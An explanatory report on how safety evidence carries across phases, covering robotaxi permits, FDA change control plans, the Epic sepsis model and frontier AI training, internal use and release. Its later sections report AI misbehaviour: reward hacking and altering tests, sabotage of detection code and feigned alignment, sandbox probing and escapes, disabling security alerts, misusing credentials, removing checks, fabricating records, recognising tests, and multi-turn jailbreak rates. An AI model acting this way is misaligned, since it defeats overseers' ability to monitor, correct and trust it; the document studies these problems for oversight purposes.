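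Good service data can replace test data for questions about common kinds of crash, as long as the vehicle, software and area remain much the same. They can't replace test data for a new city, motorway speeds or a new set of sensors, because the service has not yet operated under those conditions. They also can't justify starting the service, because they don't exist until it has started. Somebody has to accept the first driverless miles on weaker evidence, so it is important to start with a small fleet and have the power to restrict it.

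California's rules give little weight to a company's service record. To expand a deployed robotaxi service into a new area, the California DMV requires the operator to drive at least 25,000 more miles under a testing permit throughout the intended domain and to update its safety case. Millions of miles of paid service in another city do not count towards that number. The requirement is sensible for local hazards, such as hills or trams, but the old service record is much better evidence of general abilities, such as recognising a pedestrian, than 25,000 new miles. The company would do well to use that record in its safety case.

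### Duties after release

The rules are weaker on changes to software. A deployed vehicle needs an amended permit for any of seven changes, including a new area, a new type of road or a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. The list doesn't include a new version of the driving software. The manufacturer must make the updates needed to keep the vehicle safe and in line with changes in traffic law, and it can't let a privately owned car drive itself until the owner has the updates that the manufacturer has validated and released.

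Under these rules, a company needs prior approval to move into the next suburb but may not need it for a large update, which could change how the car drives far more. There is still a good reason not to require approval for every update, because companies would leave known faults on the road for longer if each repair required another 25,000 miles and a fresh application. A better trigger would depend on how much the update alters the car's behaviour, although regulators would need a way to measure that.

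California relies instead on reports about vehicles in service. Manufacturers must send the DMV crash reports and quarterly reports of the miles their vehicles drove, which are needed to calculate crash rates. They must also report each time a vehicle that doesn't need a driver got stuck in a traffic lane. Police can also issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

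Many countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States, apply United Nations vehicle regulations. One of these, UN Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Before approval, the manufacturer must show that it has processes to monitor crashes and other safety-relevant incidents once the cars are on the road, correct the gaps they reveal and update the vehicles. It must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. In early 2026 a UN working party completed a draft regulation for automated driving systems more generally. The draft combines a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with monitoring and reporting in service.

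A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects anything that the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. Otherwise, the manufacturer can proceed but must keep a record of the assessment. This avoids a new application for every small repair, but it means the manufacturer is the first to judge the importance of its own update.

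## Medical AI: testing before approval and changes afterwards

The FDA's rules for updating medical AI differ from the UN's vehicle rules. Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer can describe the updates it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can release those updates later without a new application, as long as it builds and tests them as described. Methods set during development therefore still apply once hospitals are using the product.

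### Approval once, retraining many times

High-risk medical devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective. Many moderate-risk devices need only 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. De Novo classification is another route, for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

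Under each route, FDA makes a decision about one version of the device. A cleared device needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for an approved device, which needs a supplemental application for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

Testing before approval works for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But the maker of an image-reading model can retrain it whenever new scans arrive, and may have to when hospitals buy different scanners or treat different patients. National Law Review describes this need for repeated adjustment as inherent in AI. If every retraining required its own application, a manufacturer might leave a model with a known weakness in use while it waited for approval, or decide that a small improvement didn't justify an application.

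FDA proposed a way around this in April 2019, called the "predetermined change control plan". Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to every kind of device, and FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) covers devices in general.

Section 515C, as printed in the U.S. Code, limits plans for later changes in two ways. FDA can accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak model authorised by promising to improve it. When another company seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan, it must use the version that existed before any planned changes. Otherwise companies could claim equivalence to a version whose test results FDA had never seen.

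### What goes into a plan

FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. In both versions, FDA asks for a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new version also covers labelling and quality systems, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

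In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might retrain a model to make fewer errors, accept images from new scanners, or perform better for a group of patients within the population FDA already authorised. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the model, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

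The modification protocol has to cover data, retraining, evaluation and release. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the people developing the model and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. If engineers can see the test images, they can fit the model to them, and its test score no longer predicts how well it will read other patients' images.

Reusing the same test repeatedly causes a similar problem, and even fresh tests can mislead if a manufacturer tries often enough. Suppose an update that is no better than the old version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. FDA therefore wants the protocol to state that if an update fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer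 may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a file was corrupted, but the manufacturer carries out the investigation itself.

FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a model finds 90% of the cases it should, and each update is allowed to be up to two percentage points worse than the version before. After five updates the model could find only 80%, although every update had passed. A comparison with the original, using the same margin, would stop the decline at 88%.

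In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each modification, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with them. It also has to consider the combined effect of the modifications. For example, training a model on images from a new scanner might make it less accurate on images from the old one, and a separate change to improve its speed might reduce that accuracy further.

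The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale. The plan's main effect is that significant changes it covers no longer require a new application. The manufacturer must still produce the evidence that FDA would otherwise have reviewed, but keeps it in its own records.

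FDA does not intend to review these changes again when the manufacturer next applies for something else, so a lot depends on the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for controlling design, production and changes. For premarket approval, FDA must reject a plan if it finds that the manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. For 510(k) clearance, it can withhold its decision over such a failure only if there is a substantial likelihood of serious risk to health. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) raises the question of whether FDA would turn down a plan from a manufacturer with a record of poor design controls. FDA would have good reason to, since accepting the plan means trusting that manufacturer to test its own updates for years.

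### Retraining an X-ray tool

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems misplaced, the program moves the image up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer validated the program for certain X-ray machines. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and may extend the program to other machines.

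FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model finds 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90%. The manufacturer collects images from a new machine as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model and tests it on images it has never processed. The retrained model finds 90%, and its performance on the new machine is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. The manufacturer updates the label, records the change and releases the new version without a new application.

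The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the FDA requires a new application before the manufacturer can sell it. Nobody has agreed on how to test the program's detection of collapsed lungs, or considered what happens if it misses one and the patient's image stays at the back of the queue.

FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places.

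| Device | Inside the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection still within an agreed margin | A claim to predict that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software for clinicians | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
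| Ultrasound aid for the shoulder | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some children |

A reference standard is whatever the manufacturer treats as the right answer, such as the agreed reading of several radiologists. A manufacturer that could replace the standard could make a model look better without improving it. The ventilator example is therefore the most telling in the table, because the manufacturer lost the exemption when it changed the measure, even though the modification was in the plan.

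Testing the model reliably on the new X-ray machine can require many images. If the model finds about 90% of misplaced tubes, a test with 100 such cases has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, which is more than the improvement from 85% to 90%. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 900 cases. If one image in 50 showed a misplaced tube, the manufacturer would have to collect about 45,000 images, unless it specifically sought out images of misplaced tubes. Adapting a model separately to each hospital raises the same problem, because a single hospital may see too few cases to test its own version.

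These examples all concern products with a narrow task. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, for the same reason that acceptance criteria would be.

### Design controls during clinical studies

FDA also applies one part of its quality rules before a device is on the market. An investigational device exemption lets a company test an unauthorised device on patients. FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* says that a study with significant risk needs approval from both FDA and an institutional review board, which protects participants. A study with less risk needs only the board's approval.

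The exemption excuses the company from most manufacturing rules, but not from design controls. These require a company to write down what the device must do, check that the design meets those requirements, confirm that the device suits its users, and control any changes. Device design has no exemption like the one for phase 1 drugs.

The main reason is that a latent defect in a device's design can harm patients even if every copy is made perfectly. In the preamble to its 1996 quality rule, FDA reported that faulty design had caused about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary device recalls between 1983 and 1989. In a later review, FDA attributed more than 90% of software failures to design errors. Researchers also need design records to know exactly which version they tested, because study results are hard to interpret without that information.

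The exemption removes less for AI software than it seems to, because much of what the manufacturing rules cover is factories, and copying a program takes almost no manufacturing. Most potential problems arise in the design, where the controls still apply.

On February 2, 2026, FDA replaced its quality regulation with one based on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The design requirements for investigational devices carried over under a new section number. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality Management System Regulation; Technical Amendments* (2025) changed the reference in the investigational rules from section 820.30 to section 820.10(c), kept the qualifier "if applicable", and described the amendments as editorial. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a web page on the new regulation, confirms that investigational devices are not exempt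 from the design and development requirements. The page refers to all of Clause 7 of the ISO standard, which also covers purchasing and production, but the amended investigational rules keep only the design requirements.

Design controls also let the sponsor of a study improve a device during the study. The sponsor can make some limited changes without waiting for FDA approval, and notify FDA afterwards, if it has credible information to support them. If it used design controls to assess a change, FDA asks it to state that its risk analysis found no new risks and that tests showed the design met its requirements. If it used another method, it has to summarise the supporting information. As with a change control plan, the sponsor gets more freedom to change the device because it has committed to a method of checking the changes.

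### The Epic sepsis model

Good results in development do not guarantee good results in use. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

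In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

The usual measure for a sepsis prediction model is the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports 0.63 for Epic's model, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and other company data.

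At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model flagged about 840 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and missed about 1,700. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so the hospital would have had about 7,000 alerts and roughly eight patients to check for each one who had sepsis.

Epic's own analysis was not necessarily wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic and the researchers had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. Neither more data nor a change control plan would have settled this dispute about the reference standard. If FDA had authorised a plan based on billing codes, every retrained version of the model could have passed its agreed test and still warned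 doctors too late.

Hospitals had adopted the model without FDA authorisation, so the case provides little evidence about how well FDA reviews devices. It also covers only one health system, and results may have been better elsewhere. But it is strong evidence that a developer's own figures can be too optimistic for a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model.

Epic later revised the model. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training may improve the model's results, but it gives each hospital a version that nobody has tested anywhere else.

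A 2024 paper in *NEJM AI* by Kamran and colleagues suggests why the original figures looked so good. They tested the model on about 77,000 adults in hospital at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions throughout each stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's information seems to have come from doctors who already suspected an infection, so an alert at that point gives them little new information.

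The two Michigan studies show that a test has to account for when a prediction is made, because the same model can look excellent or almost useless depending on when the evaluators take its score. Neither study establishes how well the revised model works in a hospital that has trained it on its own patients' data.

### Recalls of authorised devices

According to a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorised up to November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on data from patients.

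Only about 6% of the devices were recalled, and a recall may mean a software correction rather than the removal of a product. Some faults may have been unrelated to the AI. Widely used devices also have more chances to reveal a fault, so the link between missing validation and recalls doesn't prove that validation would have prevented them.

The early timing is harder to dismiss, because faults that emerge within months are more likely to have been present at authorisation than to have come from gradual changes in patients or equipment. Better testing before release might have caught some of them. The study doesn't compare devices with and without change control plans, so it can't show whether such plans make updates safer.

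### What agreed tests can miss

FDA presents these plans as a way to get safe and effective software improvements to users faster. A plan also makes the manufacturer set its pass mark before it knows the result, when it has less reason to pick a convenient one. An application submitted after retraining gives FDA more to examine, but by then the manufacturer has seen the data and has a finished product it wants to sell.

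The main objection is that nobody can write a test for conditions they haven't thought of. When covid-19 arrived, many patients had fevers and other signs that a sepsis model might associate with bacterial infection. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off the Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Testing on images or records from 2019 would not have revealed the problem. A manufacturer could have retrained its model that spring, passed every agreed test on old data, and released an update that worked badly on the patients in hospital at the time.

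FDA partly addresses changes in patients, equipment and medical practice by asking manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant. A plan can make such a change the trigger for retraining. FDA also asks which unusual and difficult cases the tests will include. These measures should catch gradual changes, such as hospitals replacing their scanners, better than sudden ones. After a sudden change, the manufacturer may have to withdraw an update before it has enough data to build a better one.

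Automatic updates make the objection more serious because a model could change before anyone notices that conditions have changed. The FDA is willing to consider such updates, but it acknowledges that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software may change by itself.

Monitoring after release is therefore as important as the tests. FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they make changes under a plan, and to describe in the protocol how they will do it. Among other things, it asks:

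- how the manufacturer will link injuries and other adverse events to a particular update;
- how it will notice worse results in one group of patients;
- how it will count wrong diagnoses that are not serious enough to report as adverse events;
- what it will do about an unexpected hazard, and whether it can restore an earlier version.

Wrong diagnoses need to be counted separately because an ordinary complaint system will miss many of them. If the feeding-tube program leaves an urgent image at the back of the queue, the radiologist may read it an hour later and never report a fault. The manufacturer would learn of the error only by comparing the program's output with the radiologists' final readings.

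The monitoring FDA asks for varies between change control plans. A manufacturer can argue that its device needs no monitoring beyond the general duties of all device makers, such as keeping complaint files and reporting serious injuries. Section 515C allows FDA to require that a plan include notification when the device does not work as intended, but does not oblige it to. For a model whose accuracy depends on local equipment and patients, FDA should make performance monitoring a condition of the plan, because the manufacturer will release updates that no outside reviewer has tested.

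## How hazards and test evidence change between training, internal use and release

A program that reads chest X-rays does much the same job in a laboratory as in a hospital, but a frontier model's tasks change from phase to phase. During training, it may solve coding exercises in a closed environment. During internal use, it may rewrite its developer's software. After release, it answers questions from millions of users.

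Outsiders know least about internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it probably differs from release, and calls part of this account speculative because companies publish so little about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal use and release directly. The table draws on both papers and also covers training and published weights.

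| | Training | Internal use | Release through an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what can be harmed | The company's systems; outsiders, if someone steals the model or an agent gets out | The same, plus later models that this one helps to build | Users and anyone they target | Users and anyone they target |
| What the model can reach | Practice environments, sometimes with a network connection | Private code, research data, computing clusters | Tools that customers connect | Anything its new owner connects |
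| Safeguards | Isolation and monitoring; refusal training is unfinished | Access controls and monitoring; some versions never refuse | Refusal training, filters, usage limits, monitoring | Refusal training, which others can strip out |
| Stability of the version | Changes at every step | Changes often, with no fixed schedule | Numbered versions with updates | The original is fixed, but modified copies multiply |
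| Whether the step can be undone | The company can stop the run, but the weights remain | The company can withdraw access, but the model's work remains | The company can withdraw the model | No |

More people are exposed to the model after release, but it usually has the most access to sensitive systems during internal use, so no single ranking of the phases by danger fits every hazard.

### Hazards during training

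A thief can take a model as soon as its weights exist. Chan of METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that training is much harder to undo than internal use or release through an interface. A company can end the risks from people using a model by withdrawing it, but stopping a training run leaves the weights on the company's computers. The company could delete them, but it would lose what it had paid to train and would have to find every saved copy. A stolen model may also be more dangerous than the released one, because it comes without the public version's filters and monitoring and may not yet have been trained to refuse harmful requests.

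Training can also go wrong if the scoring in reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that nobody intended. A model that has to make a faulty program pass its tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. It wastes training time, but a bigger concern is that the behaviour may remain as a latent defect. Released models do sometimes cheat. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs in November 2026, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks.

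Developers now train and test models as agents with tools, so the models can act outside the intended setting. *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes Siren, a test in which Anthropic gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed computing environments) and left something useful outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside the sandbox or tried, successfully or not, to reach something there 21% to 32% of the time. They rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

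Much of this behaviour therefore seems to come from unclear boundaries, which developers can fix easily. But a training run can involve a huge number of attempts. If a million of them presented the same opportunity for this behaviour, a 2% rate would still mean 20,000 cases.

### Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment

The best evidence that a scoring fault can cause harm in later phases comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and the safety research group Redwood Research. "Production" in the title refers to the coding tasks, which came from training Anthropic's real models.

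The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either through training on invented documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on selected coding tasks whose scoring it could exploit.

As expected, the model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. In later tests it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

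The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, using chat-style requests. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that had run only chat-style tests could have approved it for internal use as a coding agent, the kind of work in which it was still misaligned.

Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misbehaviour, and safety training that covered a greater variety of tasks also worked. A third remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer learning to associate cheating with misconduct in general. A developer who used this remedy would still have to fix the scoring to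 get a coding model that solves the tasks.

The experiment shows that real training tasks can produce this result, but not how often they do, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. The experiment still supports a requirement to check the scoring during training, just as nuclear inspectors check a weld before it is covered in concrete.

### Hazards during internal use

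Kwon and Casper write that an internal model may have more access than a public chatbot. It may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Because refusals get in the way of some research, employees may also use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. Companies accept fewer restrictions because they control the environment and know who the users are.

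This is sensible for most misuse, since an employee who abuses the model is easier to identify than an anonymous customer and has a job to lose. It is less convincing for a determined insider, who may be able to rewrite the model's instructions, and it does not address a model that misbehaves unprompted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and it took this to cover monitoring notifications. A chatbot without access to the alerts could have misread the instruction in the same way, but it could not have disabled them.

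One model's misbehaviour can also affect the next. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warns that if models behave in unintended ways while assisting with safety research, future models could be less safe, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect. Stix and colleagues worry about a more extreme case, in which a company unknowingly lets a model with hidden goals automate its research.

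Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that misaligned models were less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use. This judgment does not cover people who misuse models. For misalignment, a rule that starts at release would miss the phase that Anthropic considers more dangerous.

Stix and colleagues also suspect that companies test models less thoroughly before internal use than before release. A company has strong commercial reasons to make a model reliable before customers use it, but weaker ones before its own staff do. It may not learn what a model can do until staff work with it. Internal use can also last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper add that internal versions can change continuously, because no customer needs a stable one, so an assessment may soon be out of date.

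Some of this has improved since 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a review process before internal use, and OpenAI now treats monitoring of internal work as one of its main sources of evidence. But outsiders still depend on what the companies choose or are legally required to disclose.

### Hazards after release

Release exposes the model to people the company knows little about, some of whom intend harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

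With more users, rare failures also happen more often. If a system completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to test miles gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 3,300 conversations will fail. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could therefore still have 3,000 failures a day. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

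A company that runs the model on its own computers can look for failures its tests missed. Zhang and colleagues have Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. These percentages measure agreement with another automated system, not confirmed cases of misuse. At ten million conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms, so reviewers would have to rely on the priority scores.

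A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor its use in this way, because other people run the model on their own machines. UK AISI tested how much help language models gave with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. Most current models gave minimal practical assistance, but open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards gave substantially more. A developer planning to publish weights should therefore assess what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

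Theft of the weights remains a hazard in every phase until they are public. Learned behaviour also persists across phases, because it is stored in the weights, unless further training removes it. OpenAI looks for such behaviour with auditor agents, AI systems that repeatedly alter tasks to find ones that make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records. Any of these could happen in training, internal use or customer use, so a developer that finds one in one phase should look for it in the others.

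### Models that recognise tests

Carrying test evidence from one phase to another assumes that the model will behave the same way in both. That is doubtful if the model can distinguish tests from real work.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use. In one experimental reinforcement learning run, the rate at which the model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

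*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% during training. Such figures count only cases where the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, so the true rates may be higher. Li and colleagues instead showed 12 models a total of 746 records of tests and real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis model, on which guessing scores 0.5. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

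Asking models whether they are being tested measures whether they can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted or acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

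Anthropic was unsure how to interpret the same problem in Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* warns that the model might assist with harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than in tests. But the model's suspicion that it is being tested might also be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect real users too.

The most direct comparison so far found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models at OpenAI respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of the company's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

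The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. A model that mistakes a real warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. In an experiment to check this explanation, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their results sharply in opposite directions.

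The study covered only six models, and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that tests always make a model look too safe. OpenAI also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the scores gave some indication of which models were safer, even though they did not accurately measure how safe each one was.

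Evidence from real work avoids part of this problem but has other gaps. OpenAI points out that its internal use reflects its researchers' habits, so the findings may not apply to customers. Rare failures can take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. OpenAI also replays anonymised conversations with new models, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. If those responses are inconsistent, the new model may detect that the situation is artificial.

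### Single prompts and whole conversations

Test evidence can also fail to carry over because the test is much shorter than real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that such evals inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs.

Many safety tests send one request and score one answer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic objects to this because people draw out harmful information gradually, so a model can handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. If a model had a 2% chance of answering each message badly, independently of the others, it would give at least one bad answer in 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, of five-message conversations. The real figure could be higher, because an attacker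 learns from each answer.

Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and reply to the tested model's answers. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Judging the whole conversation also helps when the questions look harmless individually but together reveal an intention to exploit someone.

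Research by Cisco, which sells security products, suggests that a single-prompt score can understate or overstate a model's vulnerability to attacks over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 commercial models. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest over several turns, about 8%. A regulator could not convert one score into the other with a standard multiplier.

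A model's settings also affect its test results. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn failure rate. Test evidence therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a company may use one configuration internally and sell another.

Anthropic criticises tests that count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but would fail a person in crisis who needs support and directions to human help. A refusal score is even less informative about internal use, where an employee may use a version that never refuses and the main concern is what the agent does with its access.

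Single-prompt tests are still useful for comparing model versions during training, when developers need quick and repeatable results. Releasing a chatbot requires evidence from long conversations, and giving an agent access to company systems requires evidence from long tasks with tools and permissions similar to those it will have in use.

### Cutting off access during training

One argument for lighter rules in training is that the developer has more control then than in any later phase. The developer decides whether the model has a network connection, and can record every action, stop the run and go back to a saved version. Outsiders cannot send the model requests. After release, the developer can still withdraw the model but cannot undo what users have already done with it. On this view, applying release standards to training would slow research and protect few people.

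Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how, in 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got from supposedly closed tests into real organisations' systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Control over access can still justify lighter rules, but the developer should first have to show that the isolation works. Isolation can also weaken the test evidence, because the more a developer cuts off, the less the environment resembles the model's later work and the more easily the model may recognise it as artificial. Even perfect isolation would not stop a model from learning to cheat on badly scored tasks, and that fault would remain in the model when employees and customers used it.

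## Laws on frontier AI: exempt research, internal use and release

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that cover frontier models. Most of the duties in each law apply at release, but each law also covers internal use or training for some purposes. Lawyers disagree about how early in a model's lifecycle the European law applies.

### When the EU AI Act begins to apply

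The EU AI Act covers both AI systems and the general-purpose models that companies build into them. Under *Article 2*, it applies to providers that place a system on the market or put it into service. Placing a system on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time, for payment or free. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". A software firm that sells a program for screening job applicants places it on the market, while a bank that builds one for its own personnel office puts it into service.

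For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Much of the disagreement about internal use comes from that omission.

Both terms come from EU product law. Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI laws have inherited its assumptions that development ends before use begins and that risk comes mainly from use outside the company. These assumptions fit a household appliance better than a model that its developer's staff already use while it is still in training.

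### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models that their providers built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Scientists can use such a system for years without coming under the Act, as long as it has no other purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model, including commercial ones, until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

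Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, one of the statements of reasons that precede the articles, says the law should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Freedom of science is a good reason for Article 2(6), because if scientists had to satisfy a regulator before building an experimental model, officials would have influence over what they study. It is a weaker reason for exempting a company while it trains a commercial product. The argument for that exemption rests on innovation, which here mostly means avoiding cost and delay.

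The recital also keeps a system within the Act if someone uses it for research but its developer did not build it solely for that purpose. A commercial chatbot, for example, is not exempt just because a chemist does research with it. Exempt research must still comply with other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

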